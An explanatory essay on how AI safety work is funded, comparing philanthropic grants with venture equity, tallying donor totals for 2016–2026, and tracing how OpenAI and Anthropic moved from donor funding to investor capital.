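# Effective altruist donors and commercial investors as funders of AI safety organisations

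## What does a grant give a safety organisation, and what does an investment give it?

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, from everyday misuse to the loss of human control over very capable systems. Donors fund part of this work through grants, which are given for a purpose and not repaid, and investors fund another part by buying equity, or company shares, which they hope to sell later for more. Founders of a safety organisation have to decide early which kind of money to look for, because the legal form depends on it. A charity has no shares to sell, and a donor who gives money to a company gets no tax deduction.

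The founders of Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive people, have used both grants and investment. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* records a grant of $1,535,480 for start-up costs in June 2023. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a company and had raised a first round from investors. It said that demand for its tests was growing fast and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. FAR.AI, a research group about a year older, stayed a charity. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), published the same month, lists commitments from several funders, which FAR.AI planned to use to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

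### Why effective altruists took up AI risk

Many donors in this field have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where money and work do the most good. Its members tend to compare causes by importance, neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much extra effort would achieve). In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, applied those criteria to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety charities. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

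Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, within 20 years. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, but a donor who multiplies the size of a harm by its probability can still rank an unlikely catastrophe very high. He found only a few organisations focused on the risks, most of them already connected to EA. His main doubt had long been whether work on the risks was tractable. He changed his mind after talking to researchers about technical problems that people could study immediately, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward signal.

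He also thought philanthropy suited this kind of slow work, since a donor can back a group for its leadership and mission well before it has results. Probably no one would have bought such research as a product in 2016.

There are now three kinds of recipient. Research charities such as FAR.AI publish their findings and train new researchers. Safety start-ups sell products or services. *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay from Manifund, a charity that runs a donation platform, gives as examples tools for monitoring AI agents and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. Frontier labs train the most capable models, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, began with safety as a stated purpose. The labs have far higher costs than the charities and start-ups, and they build the technology whose risks the other two study.

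### Grants and equity side by side

| | Grant | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The donor's staff choose the recipient; the donor then has no vote | Investors choose the company; they then hold shares and often a say on the board |
| What the organisation owes | Work on the agreed purpose, usually with reports | No repayment, but a share of the company's value |
| What the funder measures | Expected good done | Money returned as a multiple of money invested |
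| How the relationship ends | The money runs out, and the donor renews or does not | A sale of the shares or the company, or its failure |
| If the work succeeds but earns nothing | The grant has succeeded | The investor loses the money |

A donor's power over a charity comes mostly from deciding whether to renew its grant. According to *Hits-Based Giving*, published by Coefficient Giving, the funder's senior leaders formally approve grants but often defer to the specialists who know a cause best, and one grant was approved three days after it was proposed. Some of the funder's grants run for several years so that the recipient can hire with confidence. A charity with a multi-year grant has a good deal of freedom until the last year, when renewal depends on a handful of people thinking well of it.

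An investment contract gives investors power over the company. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall, 2019) describes a survey of almost 900 venture capitalists, who buy equity in young companies and hope that a few will grow enormously. They were firm about board control and about liquidation preferences, which let investors take their money out before ordinary shareholders when the company is sold or closes. They were flexible on dividends, which makes sense because their profit comes from selling the shares. The paper also cites an earlier finding that only about a third of venture-backed companies still have a founder as chief executive when they list on the stock market.

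Investors, too, provide more than money. In the survey, 87% said they gave strategic guidance and 69% said they introduced customers. For a start-up trying to sell a monitoring tool to large firms, those introductions may be worth as much as the money, but they also steer its work towards what large firms will buy.

Both kinds of funder bet on people and accept many failures, and their approaches to measurement overlap. Coefficient Giving values a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It expects a few successes to account for much of the good it does, and compares this to venture capital. Investors rely less on numbers than their reputation suggests, and a fifth of those in Gornall's survey did not forecast a company's cash flows.

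Donors and investors have different reasons to care about the harm an organisation does. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a limited company generally cannot be worth less than nothing to its shareholders, however much it harms others. A shareholder who cares only about returns can ignore any harm that doesn't lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost customer. Safety work can do harm, for instance by speeding up AI development or intensifying competition between labs, and a donor who measures a grant by the good it does has to subtract that harm. Coefficient Giving says it considers the worst plausible case before it makes a grant.

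The last row of the table matters most for research. Suppose a team finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and publishes it, and every lab adopts it free of charge. This is about the best result possible for a donor, but a total loss for an investor unless the team also has something to sell. Companies with other income sometimes give safety technology away. *AI safety needs startups*, an essay from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers, cites Volvo, which released its patent on the three-point seatbelt but still had cars to sell.

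### What a venture fund needs from a company

An investor's money commits a company to growing in value. If a fund pays $10 million for 20% of a start-up, the whole company is valued at $50 million. If the fund wants ten times its money back, its 20% has to be worth $100 million, so the company has to be worth $500 million.

Investors look for a tenfold return because most such investments fail. A fund that puts $10 million into each of ten companies and loses everything on nine of them needs a tenfold return on the tenth to break even.

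The target rises as the company raises more. Each new round creates new shares, so every existing holder owns a smaller fraction, an effect known as dilution. If later rounds halve the fund's stake to 10%, the company must reach $1 billion. The general rule is:

*company value needed = (multiple sought × money invested) ÷ share held at the end*

The assumption that the stake halves is fair. In the first half of 2026, software start-ups sold a median of 18% of the company in the seed round (usually the first), 18% in Series A, 12% in Series B, a little under 10% in Series C and 8% in Series D (Walker 2026, *Carta Data LinkedIn*). At these medians, a seed investor who starts with 20% and buys nothing more would hold about 12% after the four later rounds, and the company would then have to be worth about $840 million. Issuing new shares to employees reduces the stake further.

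Founders go through the same dilution. According to Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), the median founding team owns 56% of its company after the seed round and 36% after Series A. Founders of AI companies keep somewhat more than others. Even so, a typical team that wants to put its mission ahead of revenue no longer holds a majority of the votes after Series A, unless it has arranged for extra ones.

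A $10 million grant that a charity spends over three years pays for about $3.3 million of work a year. *Consider starting a for profit company instead*, a grantmaker's 2025 essay, implies a rough cost of $200,000 per person, so the grant would support perhaps 17 people. The start-up's $10 million would also run out after three years at that rate of spending. To continue, the charity must persuade a donor that another three years would do more good than the donor's other options. The start-up must have enough revenue to live on, or persuade new investors that it is on its way to being worth $500 million or more. If buyers would pay ten times yearly sales for such a company, reaching $500 million would require customers who spend $50 million a year.

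Grants and investments also differ in where the money would otherwise have gone. The same grantmaker argues that donors who care about these problems already spend their money reasonably well, while ordinary investors spend theirs very badly from an altruistic point of view. A grant to one safety charity may therefore come at the expense of another, whereas an investor's $10 million would probably have gone to an unrelated company. This seems right for ordinary venture funds, but the argument is weaker for investors who look specifically for safety companies, since they would probably have backed a different one.

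### Forms that mix the two

Most of the companies in this field are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, which its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Unlike a charity, it sells shares and can pay out profits, and gifts to it earn no tax deduction. Manifund judges that the form gives directors some protection from investors but that little in the law makes them put the public benefit first, which is why several companies have added special board seats or trusts.

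Luthien, a small safety nonprofit, became a public benefit corporation in 2026, partly because the start-up programme it had joined required a for-profit structure and partly because grants came too slowly for its market. When Apollo Research changed from a nonprofit to a company, the new company paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. Apollo still expects philanthropy to support some of its research.

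A charity can also charge for its services. Manifund, a nonprofit, gets most of its income from a 5% fee on donations made through its platform, so its income depends on how useful it is to donors and recipients. As a charity, it can't sell shares, but its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A donor who pays tax at 37% can give away a full dollar of income or keep 63 cents of it to invest, so a charity receives about 59% more than a company would from the same earnings.

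Foundations can also invest. A program-related investment is a loan or share purchase that a private foundation makes mainly for its charitable purpose. Under the rules of the IRS, the US tax authority, making a profit must not be a significant purpose, and one relevant question is whether investors interested only in profit would accept the same terms. Shares in a for-profit company can qualify, even if the potential return is high. A foundation could therefore buy shares in a safety start-up that commercial funds had turned down, and use any money it got back for further charitable work. *A grant isn't always the right tool* (Anderson and Brown, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of private foundations make such an investment in any given year, and attributes this to an exaggerated fear of legal complexity.

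The main doubt about this kind of investing is whether it changes anything. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, it does so only if the company ends up with more capital than it would otherwise have had. A foundation that joins a round ordinary investors were eager to fill gets shares but adds little to what the company would have raised anyway.

Some investors also act as donors. The directory *Founder Toolkit* lists Macroscopic Ventures, which makes both grants and investments and took part in Apollo's first round. It also lists Metaplanet, a fund created by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund's profits go to AI safety nonprofits.

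A donor-advised fund, by contrast, holds charitable money until it is granted to a recipient. The donor gives cash or shares to a sponsoring charity, which then has legal control of them. The donor keeps what the IRS calls advisory privileges, the right to recommend how the sponsor invests the assets and who receives them. The Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds* describes the donor as giving up ownership and control in exchange for a tax deduction. An employee of an AI company can therefore give away shares in a good year and recommend recipients much later. Until the sponsor makes a grant, no safety organisation has the money, although the donor cannot take it back.

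### Independence, scale and fidelity

Three tests help in judging what any of this money does to an organisation.

An organisation is independent if it can publish an unwelcome finding, or refuse a request, without losing income it cannot replace. This depends as much on how many other funders it could turn to as on who funds it now. BlueDot Impact argues that start-ups are more independent than safety charities, because a company that loses one investor can approach many others, while a charity has only a few large donors. BlueDot says this applies only to companies with a strong business case. And if an evaluator whose job is to criticise AI labs replaces its donors with fees from those labs, it becomes dependent on them for income.

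Scale is whether the money can grow to the size of the task. *Consider starting a for profit company instead*, written by a grantmaker, says it is extremely difficult to run a nonprofit on more than $30 million a year. This is better read as a claim about how much donors in these fields have been able or willing to give to one organisation. The legal form can't be the limit, since large universities are nonprofits.

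Fidelity to the mission is whether an organisation's work still serves its founders' purpose years later. The usual worry is mission drift, a gradual shift towards whatever funders or customers reward, which Manifund expects in both charities and companies. Not every change of course is a failure, though. BlueDot Impact points out that a plan can be wrong from the start, and that a lack of customers may reveal this sooner than a friendly donor would. An organisation that has dropped its original plan can therefore still be faithful to its mission, provided it still reduces harm from AI. Fidelity and independence don't always go together. A charity whose only donor shares its aims may stay on course for years while depending entirely on that donor. A company with a thousand customers could survive losing any one of them and still drift.

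## How much money comes from donors and how much from investors?

The thirteen donors and grant funds listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026 alone, according to Longterm Wiki. These totals are not directly comparable, because the donors' money pays almost entirely for safety work, while most of Anthropic's pays for building and selling AI models.

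### How donor funding grew

Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put the field's funding at about $6.6 million in 2016 and $9 million in 2017. The article came out in February 2017, so the second figure was mostly a forecast. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours now quotes the $9 million in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* as the amount donors gave. That is probably a little too high, because Farquhar's count also included safety work inside companies such as DeepMind.

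80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated AI safety funding in 2019 at about $40 million, counting only money connected to effective altruism. The estimate relies on Open Philanthropy's public list of grants, and the article describes its figures as extremely rough.

By 2022 Open Philanthropy was spending about $73 million a year on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process financed by Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $5 million. These figures overlap because about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income that year came from Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund awarded around $32 million before its parent company went bankrupt in November 2022, and it is unclear how much the recipients kept.

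By a rough estimate, sources outside the main funds provided another $45 million in 2023. Companies spent about $32 million of this on their own safety teams, and $11 million went to academic research, nearly all of it from one US government programme. Individual donors gave the remaining $2 million or so.

The steepest growth came later. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists funding of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. These figures cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations start). Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

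There are other figures for Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety alone, up from $46 million a year earlier. Manifund uses $409 million, the sum of two funds in Coefficient's public grants database, one for AI and a smaller one for global catastrophic risks in general. Compared with the $40 million for 2019, the different 2025 figures imply that funding grew fourfold, ninefold or tenfold. A growth rate therefore means little unless the figures for both years cover the same kinds of work.

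### Who gives the money in 2026

Manifund's table, as it stood on 1 November 2026, is the most complete recent list. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder financed mainly by Good Ventures | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 |
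| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund working mainly in Europe and Asia | not known | 100 |
| SFF | Grant process financed by Tallinn and, from 2026, Dustin Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant process modelled on SFF's | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
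| BlueDot Impact | Training charity that began making grants at scale in 2026 | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | not known | 10 |
| Manifund | Donation platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. In 2022, it provided about 86% of the money from the three main funds still operating at the end of that year. The field has become less dependent on one funder, although Coefficient's giving has more than doubled in a year. The top five funders provide 89% of the money expected in 2026.

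Most of the growth in funding comes from organisations that have cared about AI safety for years. An early version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) pointed out that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had brought in little money from new funders. Beckers, who committed €50 million in September, is a partial exception, but had been making grants in the field since 2023.

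The shares change slightly when counted by person instead of by organisation. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expects the $1 billion in Coefficient's row to come from Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures. Moskovitz also put about $29 million into SFF's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Together, these amounts would make the couple the source of about 56% of the 2026 total. Tallinn similarly gave $34 million through SFF and offered a further $10 million to Lightcone Commons, so an organisation with grants from both funds may have fewer independent backers than it seems.

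### How far to trust the total

Some of the money appears in more than one row of the table. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's platform. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August, it sent around $2 million to Lightcone Commons, and this sum appears in the rows for both Lightcone Commons and the successor fund.

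These overlaps are small. Removing BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund altogether would lower the 2026 total by $23 million, or about 1%. Manifund says that double counting shouldn't change the overall picture much, and this seems right. There may be larger overlaps that are harder to see, for example if donors advised by Longview also give through other funds in the table.

Funders' totals can also overstate AI safety funding because some include other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that $29.4 million of SFF's $34.2 million in 2025 went to AI, and most of the rest to biosecurity and other causes. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

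The forecasts are a much bigger problem. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its term for making society better able to withstand harm from AI, but by November it had published no list of them. Manifund's $250 million is an estimate of what those grants might eventually total. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that no longer exists. The earlier version of the bulletin estimated Longview's giving at about $354 million, by doubling the growth in a running total on its website over the first half of the year. Both methods are reasonable, but their estimates for the same year, made a few months apart, differ by more than $150 million.

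In a pessimistic version of the table, the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million, Longview and Macroscopic give the same amounts as in 2025, and Astralis raises nothing beyond the $60 million it had by August. The total is then about $1.46 billion, excluding the three small funds that partly pass on other people's money. This is still more than two and a half times the 2025 figure, but Coefficient's share rises to 69%. That share is probably the better measure of reliance on one funder, because most of the apparent diversification is money that other funders have not yet given.

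The row for Coefficient's own $1 billion is about right as a measure of AI funding. Manifund's notes describe the money as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics, but Muehlhauser describes it as AI grantmaking, and Coefficient counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million for the first part of 2026.

The AI figure is harder to reconcile with Coefficient's overall budget. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else. The most likely explanation is that the AI figure counts commitments, including grants that Coefficient will pay over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems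 under control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, $68 million over three. If Coefficient counts both grants in full this year, the recipients will spend well over half of that money in later years.

The public records also lag far behind actual grantmaking. In the autumn of 2026, Coefficient's database showed about $287 million of grants for the year across the two funds Manifund counts, less than Coefficient said it had committed in August alone. The database leaves out Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It probably understates 2025 as well, since the $351 million Coefficient reports for that year is more than the database shows for its whole AI fund.

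Counts of AI safety funding can miss donors' investments entirely. Coefficient has begun buying shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects to invest several hundred million dollars in this way by the end of 2027. A database that sorts grants by recipient could easily list this money under global health.

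### Totals over all years, and the Weiss-Blatt map

Annual giving is sometimes confused with the total given since the field began. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion to AI safety in total by the middle of 2026. Trace, Manifund's grant database, listed more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion on 1 November. It combines funders' lists with tax filings and disclosures by recipients. Manifund uses its own best guesses for funders that publish no figures, and AI does most of the sorting by cause, with some errors.

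Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology, maps and criticises what she calls the "AI doom" ecosystem, hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. According to Fortune (2025), she found in a separate count that a few donors connected to effective altruism had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

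Weiss-Blatt's figure and Manifund's don't conflict. Hers is a total for all years up to late 2025 and concentrates on a small circle of donors. Trace includes more than 800 funders and another year of giving, by far the largest yet. It also includes a lot of technical research with no direct connection to regulation. Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, and Manifund's table shows this just as clearly. Sacks's conclusion needs much more evidence than a funding total, because a grant to a team that studies the inner workings of AI models does very little to explain why the public distrusts AI.

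### What investors have put in

By 2023 investors had put or promised about $11.3 billion into OpenAI, most of it from Microsoft, and $1.5 billion into Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic raised another $30 billion in a round that valued the company at $380 billion. That $30 billion is about 16 times what all thirteen funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. If 80,000 Hours is right, it is also at least six times what philanthropists have ever given to AI safety.

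Investing in AI labs doesn't make investors the main funders of AI safety, because labs use the capital to buy or rent computing power, train models, pay engineers and sell the results. If a lab raises another $10 billion and spends all of it on a larger model, the amount of safety work doesn't change, and the need for it probably grows. A lab's valuation is even less informative about safety funding, since it is the price of the last shares sold multiplied by the number of shares, rather than money available to spend.

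Outside the labs, investors' money is hard to add up because investors use the term "AI safety" more loosely than donors do. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety*, a market guide, includes companies that detect fake audio and video, and others that check AI models for banks and insurers. One of its main examples is LMArena, which ranks AI models and raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. That round equals about a quarter of what the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. A donor worried about losing control of AI would probably not count ranking chatbots as safety work.

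Halcyon Futures, which both makes grants to new safety organisations and invests in them, gives a narrower figure. It reports that it has launched 30 organisations and companies, and it lists $500 million in follow-on funding. That sum includes grants as well as equity, and covers cybersecurity and biosecurity as well as safety, so the part that investors put into safety must be smaller. A total for all safety start-ups would depend mostly on which companies one counted.

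### What labs spend on safety themselves

Donations can be usefully compared with what the labs spend on safety out of their capital and revenue. A 2023 model estimated this spending by multiplying the size of each company's safety team by the typical salary there, then doubling the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. The total for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture was about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). Anthropic's share was between $6 million and $32 million, and the top of that range was about 2% of the money it had raised by then.

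The model is now badly out of date. It used median salaries of $200,000 to $360,000 at the three large labs. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that safety staff at the big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. At $2 million each, 100 researchers would cost a lab $200 million a year, as much as Longview hopes to direct in 2026. The model also doubles salaries, but experiments on large AI models need far more computing power than this allows for.

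How much a lab spends on safety also depends on what counts as safety work. OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models less likely to give harmful answers, but also makes them much better products. Labs have long outspent donors if all such training counts as safety work, but the figure could be a small fraction of that if the only research counted is what a lab would not do for commercial reasons. Anthropic would need to spend only about 6% of its February round on safety to match all the donors in Manifund's table, so which source looks larger can depend on the definition.

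Companies also give some money to outside researchers, and these amounts are easier to see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and has now distributed most of it. In October 2026 the chip-maker NVIDIA committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than Lightcone Commons expects to grant in its first round, but recipients can't use computing power to pay salaries.

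### Government money

Governments are a third source, but their grants specifically for AI safety are small. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, also a pooled fund, has more than £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but nobody has published how much each contributed. AI Forge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for one year.

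Governments also employ safety researchers directly, and lists of grants don't include this spending. 80,000 Hours writes that setting up national AI safety institutes meant finding hundreds of people with relevant experience. At roughly $200,000 per person, 300 staff would cost $60 million a year, about 3% of what the donors in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

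## Why did OpenAI and Anthropic turn from donors to investors?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and set up a company in 2019 to raise money from investors. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, was a company from the start, but the people who led its first two funding rounds were also major donors to AI safety. Both organisations turned to commercial investors mainly because computing power was so expensive.

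### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI's founding announcement (2015) listed nine backers, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, who had together committed $1 billion. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this over the following few years.

The figure was Musk's idea. Sam Altman, who co-chaired OpenAI with him, and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk urged them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

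Donors eventually gave OpenAI about $137 million in cash, according to the company's history of its finances (OpenAI, 2024). Musk gave about $38 million of this, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026). Microsoft and Google also each gave at least $50 million in cloud credits and discounts, and Amazon gave $1.8 million. Cash and computing together come to roughly $240 million, about a quarter of the pledge.

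### Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was one of the largest donors. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million, spread evenly over three years. At $10 million a year, the grant exceeded the $9 million that Farquhar had just forecast for the whole field in 2017.

The grant came with no equity, but Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and push for alignment research, meaning research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

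OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from its relationship with OpenAI rather than from the work the money paid for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. OpenAI's early statements had emphasised distributing AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

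Open Philanthropy also felt comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had other large sources of money. Open Philanthropy generally avoids funding too much of an organisation's budget, since the organisation may then answer to nobody else.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, which gained mainly the approval of a leading safety funder. That was a reasonable guess when OpenAI seemed to have $1 billion behind it. But if Open Philanthropy paid the grant in full, OpenAI gained a great deal of money as well as approval, since the grant made up more than a fifth of all the cash it ever received from donors and was nearly as much as Musk gave.

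It is hard to say what Open Philanthropy got, because nobody can know what the board would have decided without Karnofsky. He represented the safety donors and was still a director in March 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm and stopped relying on donors.

### The turn to investors in 2019

In 2017, while training a system to play the video game Dota, OpenAI found that it needed far more computing power than it had expected. That July its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email published by OpenAI that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Ten billion dollars is 73 times all the cash OpenAI ever raised from donors.

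The founders were soon discussing a change of legal form, and Musk, OpenAI's biggest donor, did not think donations could pay for its plans. Notes of a September 2017 call, published by OpenAI, record him asking how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation that was still an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". He left the board in February 2018, citing a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work, and reduced his donations. In December he told the remaining founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions a year immediately.

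OpenAI's competitors also had cheaper computing. Many corporate AI labs belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses, so they didn't pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019).

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company that the nonprofit would control and that would cap investors' returns. OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers. The first round raised a little over $100 million from investors including Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

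Microsoft followed in July with $1 billion. Altman said this was cash and not cloud credits (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). But OpenAI also agreed to run its projects exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, so a good part of the cash presumably went back to Microsoft.

Altman was probably right that donors would not provide the $10 billion OpenAI then expected to need. But the remark he made that October, which gave Vanian's article its title, was doubtful if taken literally. Vanian points out that the charity United Way raised $4.6 billion a year, so three years of its income would have covered OpenAI's needs. United Way, however, raises its money from a very large number of people and supports a wide range of local causes. OpenAI was a single research lab and had already lost its biggest donor.

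Investors' money soon changed what OpenAI did. In March 2019 it said it was focusing exclusively on new technology, not commercial products. By 2020 it needed to show that the technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product. Meanwhile, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings reported by WTOP, and in 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions.

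Most of this history comes from OpenAI itself, which had reasons to tell it this way. It published the 2024 account while arguing for another restructuring, and the emails while Musk was suing it over its move away from nonprofit status. A jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Brian Merchant argues in an analysis for the AI Now Institute that OpenAI's lack of a business model at launch doesn't show that its founders had no interest in profit. The 2017 emails make the computing-cost explanation credible, because they were private and date from before OpenAI had any investors to please. They don't rule out a profit motive, though, since the founders could have needed billions for hardware and also wanted to get rich.

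### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic never went through a charitable stage. In May 2021 it announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A led by Jaan Tallinn (Anthropic, 2021). Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit funder. Anthropic planned to spend the money on computing-intensive research to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected to focus on research in the near term and deploy the systems later.

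The next round, a $580 million Series B in April 2022, was almost five times as large. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led it. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, as did two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Anthropic said it would use the money to build large-scale infrastructure for experiments on the safety of AI models. The round came to more than $14 million for each of its about 40 employees, so salaries could account for only a small part of the money. Most of the rest was for computing.

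The two rounds raised $704 million, about eight times what the three main safety funds still operating at the end of 2022 gave that year. Not all of the money came from donors, but some donors were clearly willing to risk far more on shares in one company than they gave the whole field in grants. Unlike grants, the shares could also leave them with more to give away later.

### The dispute over Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

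Anthropic's leaders have played down its connection with effective altruism (EA). In 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she was not an expert on EA, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that EA was not a theme of the organisation.

People in the movement called these remarks misleading, and they had plenty of evidence. In its 2017 write-up of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky later married her, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025. Dario Amodei and Askell were among the first 70 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income.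 Critics also pointed out that Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, three of the largest funders in EA's history, had all invested early in Anthropic. Several thought the company was distancing itself from a name that had become a liability, partly because of FTX's collapse.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist partly defended the company, saying that it is far more influenced by EA than almost any other large company, but far less than organisations that belong to the movement. He thought the published quotations were misleading on their own, and noted that some of Anthropic's strongest opponents are also effective altruists.

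This describes the company fairly, but it doesn't make the original remarks accurate. Daniela Amodei may well not think of herself as an effective altruist, and outsiders can't check that, but Anthropic's funding is easier to check. People closely connected to EA led both of the rounds that paid for its first two years, which a reader of the interview would not have guessed.

### From Google and Amazon to the stock market

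Anthropic's investors changed in 2023. Google bought a stake for about $300 million early in the year, and the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September. Later rounds were far larger.

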